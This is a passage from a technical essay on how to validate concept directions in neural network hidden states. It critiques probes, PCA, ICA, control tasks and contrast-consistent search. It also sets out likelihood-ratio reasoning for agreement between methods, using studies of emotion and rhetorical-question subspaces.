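A probe can be accurate on held-out examples from its own dataset and still miss the concept, because those examples contain the same correlations as the training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied this in ResNet50, which is a convolutional image classifier, not a transformer. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object.

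The second probe's training data did not include the object, but the probe detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62, while the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object.

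The conclusion may be right, but these numbers don't establish it, because false positives are shifted toward the first probe's direction even if the data contain no misleading feature. Suppose we select the present-tense examples that the best probe in the original two-coordinate example, w = Σ⁻¹δ, mistakes for past tense. Selecting from a Gaussian class by wᵀh moves its mean along Σw, which is δ. On average, the false positives therefore differ from the other present-tense examples exactly along the tense direction, although none of them is in the past tense. A second probe trained on them would be as well aligned as the first.

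Images provide better evidence that a good accuracy score can't show whether a probe has learned to detect cars or roads. The images that maximised the car probe's score showed roads and vegetation, and probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

In the same experiments, all 148 training sets were perfectly separable, so the data constrained the probes very little, and without a penalty the direction depended on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, while Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, reaches noticeably different directions. Two researchers with identical images and labels could therefore report different directions because their software had different default settings.

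### What control tasks can detect

High accuracy may also mean that a probe has memorised its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the real task is to predict parts of speech from 45 tags, "dog" might receive the tag for a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

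They used hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent text model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer is no better than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but far better at memorising words. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first, at 96.6%, but had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Some of the first layer's apparent advantage may therefore come from easier access to word identity.

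*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is trivial, because a lookup table of each word's training label is enough to solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore measures both how easily a probe can read word identity from the hidden states and how much the probe can memorise.

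For concept directions, a more serious limit of control tasks is that a probe can pass with high selectivity while reading sentence length instead of tense. Random labels have no systematic correlation with length, topic or likelihood, so such a probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Control tasks are also less useful for whole sentences that occur only once, because no probe can carry a memorised label over to a new sentence, so control accuracy is always near chance.

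Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, extend the control-probe method from accuracies to subspaces. They take one subspace from the weights of a probe and another from the weights of its control probe, and compare how strongly the next-token loss responds to changes within each. Across 12 tasks in Pythia 1B, the response was stronger in the real probe's subspace in 90% of the measurements from training step 64 onwards. This comparison removes the effects of word identity, but not those of any nuisance variable that correlates with the real labels.

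### PCA and ICA depend on the choice of prompts

Label errors don't affect PCA or ICA, but the choice of prompts does, because it determines which variables differ between examples and by how much. In the running example with three coordinates and r = 0.3, the first principal component was 84 degrees from the tense direction because sentence length dominated the variance. If we keep only long sentences, half in each tense, the angle falls to 30.5 degrees. Selecting those sentences required labels, even though the calculation itself still uses none.

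ICA has a different weakness: it always returns uncorrelated scores, so it can't match two correlated concepts exactly. In whitened coordinates, two concepts whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 are 72.5 degrees apart, while ICA's components are 90 degrees apart. If the error is split equally, each component is 9 degrees from its concept. At a correlation of 0.9, each is 32 degrees away.

Contrast pairs cancel only the nuisance effects that are the same in both members, even though they seem to hold everything but the concept fixed. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly they can fail in tests of PCA, clustering, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that tries to find what a model knows without labels.

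CCS pairs each question with the answers "Yes" and "No" and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is low when one of them is close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that these terms can't single out truth. For any yes/no property of the questions, both terms are zero if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for questions that don't. A linear probe may not be able to express every such property, but the loss doesn't favor truth over the others.

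Before fitting any method, they normalised the "Yes" and "No" states separately. For PCA, this amounts to centring the within-pair differences, which is appropriate here because the average difference mostly encodes which word comes last. Truth appears in the variation around that average, because the centred difference changes sign depending on whether "Yes" is correct.

In the main experiments, the researchers used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With the standard prompt, all three methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for every unsupervised method. PCA and clustering now predicted the added word, as did CCS for many of its 50 random starts.

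Both members of a pair end in the same added word, so subtracting one hidden state from the other would have removed the word's effect if it were purely additive. The word probably changed how the final token's hidden state encoded the difference between "positive" and "negative", an interaction that the additive model leaves out.

A more realistic version added a sentence in which someone called Alice gives an opinion, chosen at random regardless of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature could simply record whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

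When the prompt described Alice as someone who always answers wrongly about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes matched her answers on those questions, while PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to interpret questions literally raised accuracy, particularly for PCA and clustering, although it didn't change which answers were true. CCS and PCA, which used the same contrast pairs, also made the same predictions more often than independent methods with their accuracies would, even though PCA ignores the consistency condition.

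### Checks on labels and data

Four checks catch most of these problems, and the equations above say what to expect from each:

1. **Relabel.** Ask a second annotator to label the examples, or use a different written definition, and refit. Random disagreements should change the direction no more than resampling does. If it moves further, compare the examples that changed labels to see what they have in common. For a graded concept, move the threshold as well.
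2. **Change the negative class.** Fit the direction against at least two different sets of negatives, including hard ones that share the concept's usual context, such as roads without cars. Report the angle between the results.
3. **Balance known nuisance variables.** Calculate δ separately for long and short sentences, or for each topic, and average the results with equal weights. In the additive model every group gives δ_c. If the groups disagree, their differences are informative too. For affirmative and negated statements, half the sum of the two differences of means lies along t_G and half their difference lies along t_P.
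4. **Refit across datasets.** Train on each dataset, test on all the others, and report every result instead of an average. Accuracy well below 50% means that the direction has reversed, and averaging it with a good result would hide this. A classifier that sees only the words gives a baseline for each pair of datasets.

Balancing is easiest when researchers generate the data themselves. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way an object faces. No nuisance variable in the scene therefore correlates with the label. But researchers can rarely change just one property of a text. Inserting "not" changes a statement's truth, length, likelihood and polarity, so they have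 to vary these separately to find out which one the direction follows.

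## Deciding how much agreement counts as evidence

When a probe, PCA and ICA return similar directions for a concept, the argument that the direction is real has three premises:

1. The methods use different criteria.
2. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one method is unlikely to turn up in another.
3. The methods agree more closely than chance would explain.

If all three premises hold, the methods are unlikely to have made the same error by chance, and they have probably found something real in the hidden states. "Real" could mean that the direction would reappear in a new sample, that it follows the concept rather than something that accompanies the concept, or that the network uses it. Agreement is mostly evidence that the direction would reappear. It is weak evidence that the direction follows the concept rather than a nuisance variable, unless the methods also used different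 data. Testing whether the network uses the direction requires interventions.

### Testing the premises

In their ordinary forms, linear probes, PCA and ICA use different criteria. But a heavily penalised probe and uncentred PCA on the differences between well-matched pairs both return nearly δ, the difference of means, so comparing them amounts to calculating δ twice.

Independence is usually the weakest premise, because all the methods are typically fitted to the same examples. Suppose we draw 1,000 examples of pure noise with 4,096 coordinates and label them at random. The sample δ and the weights of a heavily penalised probe will have a cosine near 1, even though the labels are unrelated to the data. If we fit each method to a different half of the examples, the cosine will typically be about 1/64.

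Using separate samples removes shared noise, but not biases from a shared dataset design. If past-tense sentences are longer in both samples, both estimated subspaces will include sentence length. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the estimates come from datasets designed in different ways.

To test the third premise, researchers need a baseline that reproduces both the covariance of the data and their search. If an artefact had a 5% chance of producing agreement at any one layer, and 32 layers were independent, it would produce agreement in at least one layer 81% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are closely related, but a study that reports its best layer should still compare it with the baseline's best layer.

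### The likelihood ratio

We can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement if the structure is real) / P(agreement if it is an artefact)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the agreement. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the cosine is high. We need to define "agreement" in advance, for example as a cosine above 0.8. We also need to name the artefact, because the ratio can be large for one artefact and close to 1 for another.

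Suppose the artefact is a nuisance variable that happens to correlate with the labels. There are ten equally likely candidates, and each is equally likely to correlate with either class. If both methods use the same dataset and preprocessing, the same nuisance variable affects both, so we assume they agree 90% of the time even if the concept has no direction of its own. If two people design separate datasets from scratch, an artefact produces agreement only if the same variable dominates both datasets with the same sign, which has a probability of 1 in 20. Real structure also produces agreement less often with separate datasets, because they differ in other ways.

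| Case | Agreement if real | Agreement if artefact | Likelihood ratio | Probability of real structure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and preprocessing | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Separate datasets, designed independently | 70% | 5% | 14 | 93% |
| Separate datasets, 50% chance of a common bias | 70% | 52.5% | 1.33 | 57% |

The last row might describe two datasets written by the same language model. The probabilities in the table are invented, but whatever their values, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of agreement under the artefact. For the shared dataset that limit is 1.11, and better methods can't raise it.

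ICA adds little evidence in the first case. If the probe and PCA already follow the same nuisance variable, ICA will probably follow it too, so its ratio is again close to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the methods were independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

When the artefact is noise, researchers can estimate the denominator by shuffling the labels. When it is a nuisance variable, they can run the whole procedure on labels for that variable and measure how well the methods agree. The methods can agree better on a nuisance variable than on the concept, because agreement with PCA depends on how much variance a variable causes. In the running example with three coordinates, suppose that tense, the concept, is uncorrelated with length, the nuisance variable. If we label the sentences by length, the probe, δ and the first principal component all equal (0, 0, 1), and ICA also has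 a component in that direction. If we label them by tense, the probe is perpendicular to the first principal component.

### Agreement that the procedure guarantees

Several common procedures make the denominator equal to 1, or nearly so:

| Procedure | What it guarantees | A comparison that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training a probe on the top k principal components | The weights lie inside the span of those components | Train on full hidden states, then measure how much of the weights' squared length lies inside the span |
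| Running PCA on two class means, or on uncentred differences of well-matched pairs | The first component equals δ or is close to it | Run PCA on all the hidden states |
| Keeping all the ICA components | ICA and PCA have the same span | Compare individual components, chosen by a rule fixed in advance |
| Choosing the ICA component that correlates most with the labels | No other component is closer to the unpenalised probe in whitened coordinates | Choose the component from its examples in ordinary text |
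| Building a dataset in which one contrast dominates | Every method tends to find that contrast | Repeat the analysis on text with its usual variety |

Keeping only the first component in the two-coordinate running example is an extreme case of PCA reduction. A probe trained on that component alone can only point along it, so its cosine with the component rises from 0.30 to 1, while its accuracy falls from 98.9% to 74.0%.

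The effect is weaker with more components but still matters. Two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.011 in a space of 8,192 coordinates, but 0.125 if both must lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace. A random direction in that subspace also has a cosine of roughly 0.3 with the best-matching of the 64 components.

Researchers can deliberately choose a dataset in which one contrast dominates. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion was the main systematic difference between them. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and ran a centred SVD, which is equivalent to PCA. This is a sensible way to obtain clear emotion directions, but finding that the leading components relate to emotion is then not a discovery about the network, because sentences rewritten in different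 dialects would presumably have given dialect components.

As a harder test, Reichman and colleagues then compared the results with eight datasets of human writing, including German plays and Hindi short stories. For each emotion, the average vector in the human dataset had a mean cosine of 0.83 to 0.94 with its synthetic counterpart, depending on the model and language group. These datasets differ enough for agreement to be informative. But average hidden states can have high cosines because they share a large overall mean, so the relevant baseline is the cosine between mismatched emotions, such as anger in one dataset and joy in the other.

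### Rhetorical questions in 64 components

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) report both agreement that was guaranteed and disagreement that is harder to interpret. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, each labelled as rhetorical or as a request for information. They took last-token hidden states from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B and reduced them to 64 principal components separately for each dataset. They then calculated three directions: the weights of a logistic probe, the weights of a probe trained with hinge loss (the objective of a support vector machine), and δ.

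The cosine between the logistic and hinge weights was close to 1 in every layer. The two probes shared their examples, labels and 64 components, and their objectives penalise mistakes in similar ways, so their agreement is almost no evidence about rhetorical questions. The cosine between δ and the trained probes' weights was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter and about 0.5 on Reddit.

To justify the reduction, Yao and colleagues checked that it changed the AUROC of δ by less than one percentage point. They also note that the 64th component explains well under 1% of the variance. However, δ is the wrong probe for this check because a direction with very little variance hardly affects its scores, even though a trained probe can give that direction a large weight.

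We can see the difference in the earlier example with class gaps of 2 along direction A and 0.2 along direction B, and within-class variances of 1 and 0.01. Now keep only the first principal component, which lies within 3 degrees of A:

| | Both directions | First component only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of δ | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy of best probe | 92.1% | 84.3% |
| Cosine between δ and best probe | 0.20 | 1 |

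Checking δ would suggest that the reduction was harmless, even though it lowered the best probe's accuracy by eight points and created the agreement. We don't know whether reducing to 64 components had the same effect for rhetorical questions. Refitting the logistic probe with 128 and 256 components would test this directly.

The comparison between datasets is more informative because the texts and annotators differ. Directions from one dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but the cosines between the two datasets' directions were only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues conclude that the datasets share part of the rhetorical signal, but that it is encoded in several directions emphasising different cues rather than in one common direction.

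These cosines probably exaggerate the disagreement, for two reasons. The reduction used different components for each dataset, so part of each probe may lie outside the subspace available to the other. The ordinary cosine also ignores the covariance of the hidden states. For Gaussian classes, if the best probe for a dataset has an AUROC of 0.85 on it and a probe transferred from the other dataset has 0.75, their covariance-weighted cosine is 0.65.

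The rankings are better evidence of a real difference. For the trained probes in deeper layers, the rankings from the transferred direction and the dataset's own direction often had a correlation of 0.5 or lower. The overlap between the two lists of the 20% most rhetorical questions, measured as the number of questions in both lists divided by the number in either, often fell below 0.2. Unrelated rankings would give 0.11, and jointly Gaussian scores with a correlation of 0.5 would give just under 0.3.

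The top-ranked questions in each list also suggest what the directions measure. Those for the Reddit direction tended to organise a long argument, such as "Why not?" followed by several sentences of explanation. Those for the Twitter direction tended to be short retorts, though the second-ranked item was a set of genuine questions about a request for visitation rights. Both directions deserve the label "rhetorical", but they seem to measure overlapping rather than identical concepts, and a cosine alone wouldn't have shown which concepts those were.

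### Valence and arousal

Emotion is a good test of the argument because several groups have reached similar conclusions within a short time. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to excited. Joy and relief are both pleasant, but joy has higher arousal. People have rated tens of thousands of English words on both scales, so researchers can compare their results with data from outside the network.

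Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found the two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Calculate an emotion vector for each of 27 emotions, as the average hidden state of texts with that label minus the average for neutral texts. The texts came from GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments.
2. Ask the model to rate the names of the 27 emotions for valence and arousal.
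3. Run PCA on the 27 centred emotion vectors.
4. Use ridge regression to predict the ratings from the vectors' scores on the principal components. The weights define a valence axis and an arousal axis in hidden-state space.

In Llama, the predictions correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. This close agreement between PCA, the regression and the model's answers comes partly from the method, because ridge regression on principal components can return only directions inside their span, and it fits its weights to match the ratings.

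With 27 emotions, the regression can also fit random ratings. Ordinary regression on k components would then give a typical correlation of √(k/26) between fitted and actual ratings, which is 0.62 for ten components and 0.88 for 20. A ridge penalty lowers these values. Sun and colleagues don't report the number of components, the penalty, or a correlation for emotions left out of the fit, so their correlation of 0.87 for arousal is hard to interpret.

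The evidence for valence doesn't depend on the regression. PCA finds the first component without using any ratings, yet that component alone correlated with valence at 0.89 in Llama's layer 4 and above 0.80 in most of the middle layers. A single component's correlation with 27 random ratings is typically within about 0.2 of zero, so searching over layers can't explain the result. The best single component for arousal correlated at 0.54, but a search over all 26 components at one layer would find a correlation that high with random ratings about one time in ten.

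Sun and colleagues then repeated the regression with human ratings. The correlation for arousal rose to 0.95, and the new axes were close to the old ones, with cosines above 0.90 for valence and above 0.65 for arousal at every layer of all three models. Both regressions used the same vectors and components, so the axes are similar mostly because the ratings are similar. This agreement supports the claim that the models rate emotion words much as people do, but adds little evidence about the hidden states.

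Sun and colleagues' best check used new inputs. They projected the hidden states of 44,728 words onto the axes and compared the scores with human ratings. The highest correlations across layers were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis explained only about 5% of the variance in the ratings. The reported p < 10⁻¹⁶ does not show a strong relationship, because with this many words even a correlation of 0.04 would reach that threshold. They suggest that the arousal of a word is hard to judge without context. That is plausible, but we would also expect a low correlation if the regression had overfitted its 27 points.

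They also report that the emotions form a circle in the valence–arousal plane, as in James Russell's well-known psychological model. They measure circularity as the average distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. The highest values were 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3 8B and 2.76 in Qwen3 14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, so the Qwen results are weak evidence of a ring. The layout also isn't independent of the ratings, because when the scores correlate this strongly with both ratings, a plot of the scores has to resemble a plot of the ratings.

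In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to classify comments from GoEmotions. They trained a logistic probe for every pair of emotions and used its test accuracy as the distance between the two. Instead of fitting axes to ratings, they drew a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as closely as possible, then rotated and rescaled it to fit human ratings. They compared the fit with those from 2,000 shuffles of the emotion labels. The fit was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The shuffled maps could be rotated just as freely, so this baseline is fair for a single layer.

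A second map, based on the cosine distances between average hidden states, also matched the ratings. Choi and Weber call these distances unsupervised, but calculating an average for each emotion requires every comment's label. Both maps also used only comments that the model had classified correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, which are presumably the ones with the most obvious emotions. The second map therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on logistic regression, but it could still depend on this selection of comments.

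The remaining studies used stories. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and averaged the hidden states for each emotion. They then removed the principal components that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral text. The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used nearly the same method in Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

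Choi and Weber argue that the convergence of their findings with those of Sun and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues, which they call independent studies, strengthens the evidence. How much it does so depends on what the studies had in common:

| Study | Networks | Text | Source of the dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B | GoEmotions | Ridge regression on components of 27 emotion vectors |
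| Choi and Weber | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B | GoEmotions, correctly classified comments only | Map of distances between emotions |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by the same model | Components of 171 emotion vectors |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B, Gemma 4 E4B | Stories by each model, given to both | Components of 171 emotion vectors |

The four studies use different networks, and comments and stories are quite different kinds of text. But two of the studies share a dataset, and the other two share a procedure and the same 171 emotions. All four start from texts selected or written to differ in emotion, and from averages that use every emotion label. A list with many pleasant and many unpleasant emotions also has a large variance in valence before any network processes it.

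The studies agree less about the shape. Sun and colleagues describe a circle, while Choi and Weber describe a V with neutral comments at its vertex. Part of the difference may come from the neutral class, which Choi and Weber include in the V but Sun and colleagues only subtract as a baseline. Counting both shapes as confirmation of the same psychological model makes agreement easier to reach, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

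Van der Ben and colleagues provide the cleanest test because they changed the text while keeping the network fixed. In Apertus, the correlation between the first component and valence was 0.72 with its own stories and 0.75 with Gemma's at the same layer. In Gemma, it was 0.79 with Apertus's stories and 0.80 with its own. The correlation between the second component and arousal depended much more on the text. It never exceeded 0.21 in either network with Apertus's stories, but with Gemma's stories the highest values in the two networks were 0.45 and 0.41.

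The likelihood ratio for valence is therefore very large if the alternative is sampling noise or a peculiarity of one dataset. It is close to 1 if the alternative is that the direction follows pleasant and unpleasant wording, since emotional comments and stories would contain such words in all four studies. In one experiment that addresses wording, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the scores on their emotion vectors changed with it. A few examples like this do more to rule out wording as the explanation than another dataset of emotional text would.

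The evidence for arousal is much weaker. The high correlations come from a regression on 27 emotions or from particular sets of stories, and the results on new words and other stories are low. Repeating the regression with each emotion left out in turn would take little compute and would show how much of the 0.87 is overfitting.

### What disagreement can mean

Disagreement also has a likelihood ratio. In the table of invented cases, estimates from independently designed datasets disagree 30% of the time if the structure is real and 95% of the time if it is an artefact. Disagreement would then lower the probability that the structure is real from 50% to 24%. But if we compare a probe with the first principal component, and only 20% of real concepts cause enough variance for PCA to put them first, disagreement is almost as likely for a real concept (80%) as for an artefact (95%). The probability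 then falls only to 46%.

Disagreement between the methods can therefore be evidence of how the hidden states are arranged, even when it isn't evidence about whether a concept is real. Once comparing split halves of the data has ruled out sampling noise, the disagreement has four likely explanations, and each produces a different pattern in the results.

If a probe and another method disagree on reading directions but agree on writing directions, this is probably because the probe's weights cancel correlated nuisance variation, as in the running example.

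A probe can read a variable accurately even if the variable explains little of the variance in the hidden state. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated networks whose input depends on two numbers. In an untrained network, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the hidden layer had about 100 units. But predicting the hidden states from the two numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in wide untrained networks, compared with 99% after training with a strong penalty on large weights.

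In this case, agreement with PCA adds information because it distinguishes a variable that dominates the hidden state from one that a probe can only recover. A binary concept explains a share of the variance equal to ¼‖δ‖² divided by the total variance. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that this share can't exceed the first principal component's, so they suggest dividing the concept's share by the component's. In the running example, tense explains 33% of the variance and the first component 84%, so tense reaches about 40% of the possible maximum. A low score isn't evidence that a language model lacks the concept, since a hidden state also encodes much other information.

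A model can encode a concept redundantly, so two methods can find different subspaces that both contain the information, as Naowarat and colleagues found for gender in BERT. A researcher can test for this by removing each subspace in turn and checking whether the other still predicts the concept. If it does both times, the question of which method found *the* concept subspace has no good answer. Features correlated with the concept can produce the same result, so the test data should include examples where the likely substitutes don't match the concept.

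If a concept's values lie on a circle, the plane of the circle can be well defined even though no particular axis within it is. Suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and equally spaced on a circle of radius R. The variance is then R²/2 along every axis in the plane, so small amounts of noise determine which axis PCA ranks first. ICA based on kurtosis can't distinguish the axes either, because the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along all of them. A probe does give a specific axis, but that axis depends on the labels. Separating Monday from the other days gives one direction, and separating weekends from working days gives another.

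When two methods find the same plane, the principal angles between their planes are zero, but the axes they choose within it can still be perpendicular. Axes chosen at random in the same plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64. For a concept with more than two values, researchers should therefore compare planes or larger subspaces before comparing axes, and should check for nearly equal eigenvalues.

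A stable space can have an unstable leading axis even for emotions, which are less symmetrical than weekdays because valence accounts for more of their variance than arousal does. In Gemma 4 E4B, with Apertus's stories, the correlation between the first component and valence fell from its peak to near zero within a few layers. Yet the arrangement of the 171 emotion vectors changed little between any two layers, according to a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that the information about valence survives. If so, it may have moved to a later component. They could check this by using several components to predict the valence of emotions left out of the fit.

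## Testing the shared subspace with new data and interventions

The easiest way to test a subspace on which several methods agree is to apply it, unchanged, to texts that were not used to fit it. Comparing the network with a randomly initialised one takes little more work. Models whose true variables are known must be trained from scratch, and interventions require running the network again for every change to a hidden state.

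### New wording and new domains

Researchers should fix the directions, the number of dimensions and any threshold before testing on new text, so that the test is fair. To test agreement as well as accuracy, they can adapt the split-half comparison by using two domains instead of two halves, fitting the probe on one domain and PCA or ICA on the other, then calculating the principal angles between the two subspaces.

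Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested new wording in this spirit. In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the prompt, such as continuing a list of countries and their capitals. They estimated a 73-dimensional subspace for such relations in Llama 3 8B and wrote prompts for five relations in three formats: symbols, full sentences, and questions with answers. For each prompt they calculated how much the examples changed the hidden state. They then measured how well these changes clustered, using the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, separate clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones:

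| Part of the hidden state | Clustering by relation | Clustering by format |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Concept subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| Everything outside it | 0.022 | 0.173 |

The subspace clearly separates relations better than formats, but the clusters could reflect the answers instead of the relations. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to predict answers, which stay the same when a question is reworded, and capitals resemble each other more than they resemble languages. A harder test would use relations left out of the fit.

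### Networks with random weights

A randomly initialised transformer can give clear results because its hidden states depend on the input words. The hidden state at "walked" includes that word's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the network's input, and this differs from the embedding of "walks". A probe can learn the difference, much as it did in Kutluozen and colleagues' untrained networks, and the difference of means will also reflect it.

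Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, studied an intermediate case. They left all the inner layers at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction. For comparison, they also trained whole networks on the same tasks. The table gives the share of variance that the top ten principal components explained after the last layer:

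| Task | Fully trained | Random inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 13.8% | 44.7% |
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 87.3% | 63.5% |
| Finding a value in a long list | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Checking brackets | 98.2% | 80.9% |
| Predicting text in children's stories | 17.6% | 31.7% |

The hidden states of the models for the first four tasks had 1,024 coordinates, so ten components would explain about 1% of the variance if it were equal in every direction. These models were not trained on natural language, and their inner layers were not trained at all. Variance can therefore be concentrated in a few dimensions without language training or trained inner layers. The last row is a weaker control because that model's embeddings were trained on stories.

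Zhong and Andreas explain the pattern by what they call subspace selection, in which training the embeddings steers the hidden states into a small subspace where the random layers already compute something useful. In the model for modular addition, this training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in a circle, as in fully trained models, although the inner layers remained random.

For a pretrained model such as Llama, two controls are therefore useful. Randomising every weight shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the choice of words. Randomising every weight except the trained embeddings shows how much comes from those two factors and the embeddings together. In each control, researchers should repeat the whole comparison of methods, not only the probe. If the probe and PCA have a cosine of 0.80 in the trained network and 0.78 in the control with trained embeddings,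 their agreement is almost no evidence of what the later layers learned, although the direction may still be real and those layers may still use it.

### Models whose true variables are known

Researchers who train a model on artificial data can compare their estimates with variables they put into the data. *Transformers learn factored representations* does this with five small random processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits one of three or four symbols. The five symbols determine a single token out of 432, and the parts can't be seen in the token's number. The main model was a four-layer transformer with 120 coordinates in its hidden states, trained only to predict the next token.

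The best possible prediction requires using the tokens so far to track each process's hidden state. Three numbers describe what an observer knows about each process, but a constraint on them leaves two free dimensions. The transformer needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions if it represents the five processes separately, or 3⁵ − 1 = 242 if it represents every combination jointly.

The researchers recovered the subspaces in two ways:

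1. **Linear regression.** They predicted the true numbers for each process from the transformer's hidden states. The predictions reproduced the expected shapes for all five processes, and the errors fell throughout training.
2. **PCA with one process varying.** They held four processes fixed and let the fifth vary, subtracted the mean hidden state for each fixed setting, pooled the results over many settings and ran PCA. Subtracting the mean is right here, because it removes the effects of the four fixed processes and leaves the variation of interest.

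After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance, close to the 10 predicted for separate representations and well below the 135 predicted for a joint one. (The joint prediction is below 242 because some of the joint representation's dimensions have very little variance.) At initialisation, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance.

The subspaces were also nearly perpendicular. The five processes needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately, while the combined data needed 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. During training, the overlap fell only for the first two components of each process, the number the theory predicts.

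This is better evidence than agreement between two estimates, since both methods could have failed to match the known variables. However, we know only the value of each variable and the number of dimensions, not the direction in which the transformer should represent each variable. The PCA also relied on knowing which process was varying, much as contrast pairs rely on knowing the concept.

These models are an easy case for PCA because the five processes cause nearly all the variance. Tense doesn't do that in Llama, so PCA's success here is an upper limit on what to expect from it in a language model. These models would also be a good test for ICA, since the processes are independent in one experiment and depend on each other in another.

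### Patching part of a hidden state

An estimate can match a variable without affecting what the network does. To test for an effect, researchers run the network on two prompts and copy part of one hidden state into the other. Let P be the matrix that projects a hidden state onto the estimated subspace. Subspace patching replaces h with

h + P(h′ − h)

where h′ is the hidden state from the other prompt, called the donor. The part of h inside the subspace now comes from the donor, and the rest is unchanged. If the subspace carries tense and the donor is in the past tense, the network should continue as if the sentence were in the past tense.

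A change in the output is hard to interpret without controls:

- **Patching the whole state** gives the largest effect to expect at that layer and token.
- **Patching the orthogonal complement**, which is everything perpendicular to the subspace, tests whether the information is elsewhere too.
- **Patching a random subspace of the same dimension** tests whether any change of that rank would do.
- **Patching a subspace estimated for an unrelated task** tests whether any subspace with meaningful content would do.
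- **Swapping two concepts** tests whether the output changes to the donor's concept, not merely away from the original one.

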